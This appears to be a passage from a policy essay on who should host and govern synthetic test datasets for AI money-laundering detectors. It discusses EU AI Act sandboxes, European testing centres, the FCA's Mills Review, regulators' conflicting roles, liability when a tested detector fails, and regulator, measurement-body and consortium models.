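A sandbox also doesn't have to come with test data. The introduction to the Commission's rules encourages authorities to "offer or refer to" places where firms can run tests, but doesn't mention supplying datasets. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the AI Act does connect sandboxes with developing tools for testing. A sandbox could therefore eventually produce a common test. Marcelin raises the problem that some countries will give their authorities more resources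 than others, and that firms may choose the least strict sandbox. If every sandbox used the same test, firms would gain less by doing so.

The four testing centres supply test data, but it is mostly real rather than synthetic and mostly goes to one customer at a time. They cover manufacturing, health, farming and food, and cities, so none specialises in financial crime. The health centre's online catalogue lists 77 services, including some in which hospitals in Rennes and Grenoble build a dataset from patients' records. A firm first needs approval from the French data protection authority, favourable scientific and ethical opinions, and a contract, and it must have used the hospital's feasibility and advice services.

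The catalogue includes some synthetic data. Politecnico di Milano, an Italian university, generates artificial patients with realistic anatomy and fluid flow for developing and testing AI and for simulating medical devices. LNE can add artificial noise or faulty records to a test dataset to see whether a system can handle them.

FIWARE, an open-source software foundation, was too generous when it compared the centres to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests cars. Euro NCAP puts competing cars through the same tests and publishes the results, so buyers can compare them. The health centre mostly tailors its services to the customer, who gets a private report. A firm may learn a lot from its report, but a hospital choosing between two products can't use such reports to compare them.

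### When the regulator is adviser, examiner and judge

A regulator that supplies a test may also advise firms and later decide whether to punish them. Suppose it tells a small firm that its detector misses split payments. The firm fixes this and scores well on the test, a bank buys the detector, and the bank then misses a large laundering scheme. The regulator would be investigating a failure that its own advice and test may have helped cause. It would also find it harder to admit a serious fault in the test, because that would cast doubt on earlier decisions. Firms may also hide weaknesses from an adviser who can fine them.

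The EU has given several of these roles to one body, the Commission's AI Office. The July 2026 amendments allow the Office to run a sandbox for certain systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. For the same systems, the Office is responsible for any independent tests the law requires before a high-risk product goes on sale, and it alone enforces the rules against providers.

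The amendments separate the roles to some extent. The Commission must give the testing to notified bodies, organisations that governments have authorised to check products, and can immediately take the work away from one that does it badly. But the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the company whose product it tests pays it directly. That creates a second conflict, because a strict tester may worry about losing customers.

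The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA build its own ability to assess AI models and systems within its AI Lab, drawing on firms, model developers and researchers. Otherwise, Mills argues, the FCA may have to rely on what firms and model providers report about their own products.

However, Mills wants this work to stay small. It should produce practical findings "rather than building large-scale infrastructure", and it should not become a certification function or duplicate existing tests. The recommendation doesn't mention synthetic data, but these limits would affect a shared test. An eight-week sprint with a synthetic dataset fits them well, but a permanent service that scored every detector against a pass mark would almost certainly break them, whatever the FCA called it. Without ranking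 anyone's product, the FCA could still publish what it learned about types of detector, such as whether neural networks find long chains of payments better than simple rules do.

The FCA would still have conflicting roles if it avoided certification. Mills also wants it to talk to developers earlier and advise them on design choices, and it would later supervise the banks that used the resulting products. The FCA could reduce the conflict by publishing its advice and keeping the advisers off enforcement cases. Its board and executives will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

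### Whether a good score could excuse a failure

A bank that missed a laundering scheme might say that its detector had caught 90% of the criminals in the regulator's synthetic data. In the UK, senior managers at financial firms are personally accountable for their areas and may have to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent a failure. Choosing a product that scored well on the regulator's data would probably count in a manager's favour.

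Testing a detector on a public body's synthetic dataset shouldn't be enough by itself to clear a bank of blame if the detector fails. Mills writes that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even when they don't directly control how a model behaves, and that firms should keep testing systems after they start using them. A bank that never checked the detector on its own customers would have a weak defence, especially since the FCA has warned that banks need to run that check.

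EU rules are similar. Leaving a sandbox doesn't count as approval to sell a product, and the authorities won't presume that the product complies with the law. But they should take the sandbox's report "positively" into account to speed up later checks. The AI Act also protects firms from administrative fines if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to other people.

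Disclaimers mainly protect the supplier. The FCA doesn't guarantee the accuracy, completeness or reliability of the research note about its money-laundering data, and accepts no responsibility for losses from relying on it. That disclaimer covers the note, not the dataset, which firms received under a contract. An official test would also need terms for the data and the scores.

A dated list of known faults would be more useful than a general disclaimer. A bank might buy a detector in June because it scored well on data that contained too few long chains of payments. The bank could hardly claim to be surprised if the supplier had announced that fault in March, but it would have a much better complaint if the supplier had known and said nothing.

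### Three possible hosts

A regulator isn't the only candidate. A national measurement or statistics body could maintain the test, or a consortium outside government could.

| | Regulator | Measurement or statistics body | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to real records | Can often require firms to provide them | Good for a statistics office's own records, otherwise limited | Only what members agree to share |
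| Knowledge of current cases | Strong, because it supervises the industry | Weaker, so it needs outside experts | Strong if banks or hospitals join |
| Skill at running tests | Often has to build it | Usually strong | Has to recruit it |
| Conflict of roles | Serious | Small, because it doesn't punish firms | Members may want their own products to do well |
| Funding | Taxes or industry fees | Mainly taxes | Has to find sponsors |

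NIST, the measurement body that runs the American face recognition tests, doesn't decide which products companies may sell, so it has little reason to defend a bad test. A statistics office would be good at handling the data, but people and firms often answer its surveys on the understanding that it will use their records only for statistics. Using those records to score commercial products could damage their trust.

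*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) offers the best-developed proposal for a consortium. Frazier models it on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959. The institute crash-tests cars and publishes ratings that influence both buyers and manufacturers. When manufacturers learned to do well in its frontal crash test, it changed the test. After manufacturers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, the institute put both through the same tests and found that the new cars cost more to repair.

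Frazier wants the consortium to measure the abilities and risks of AI models in general, so the proposal doesn't cover synthetic test data. It also depends on finding a sponsor like the car insurers, who save money when cars become safer. Frazier suggests AI insurers (if that market develops), a trust funded by the largest AI companies, or the Federal Reserve, which funds the American consumer finance regulator. The trust would have to be outside the companies' control because it would pay for testing their models. Staffing is another obstacle, because AI companies offer high salaries and better equipment.

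Banks would be the natural sponsors of synthetic datasets for testing money laundering detectors. They pay to investigate false alarms and face penalties for missing real crimes, so they would benefit from knowing which detectors work. They also hold the records needed to check a synthetic test against real alerts. But a consortium run by large banks might neglect the kinds of laundering that small banks see, and it would have a conflict of interest if a member's own detector did badly.

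The three could divide the work. A regulator could supply new typologies and arrange lawful access to records, a measurement body could generate the data and score the detectors, and banks could compare the results with their own alerts. The regulator would then have less reason to defend the test. One organisation would still need to be responsible for the list of faults and have the power to withdraw a version of the data, or each could leave mistakes for the others to fix.
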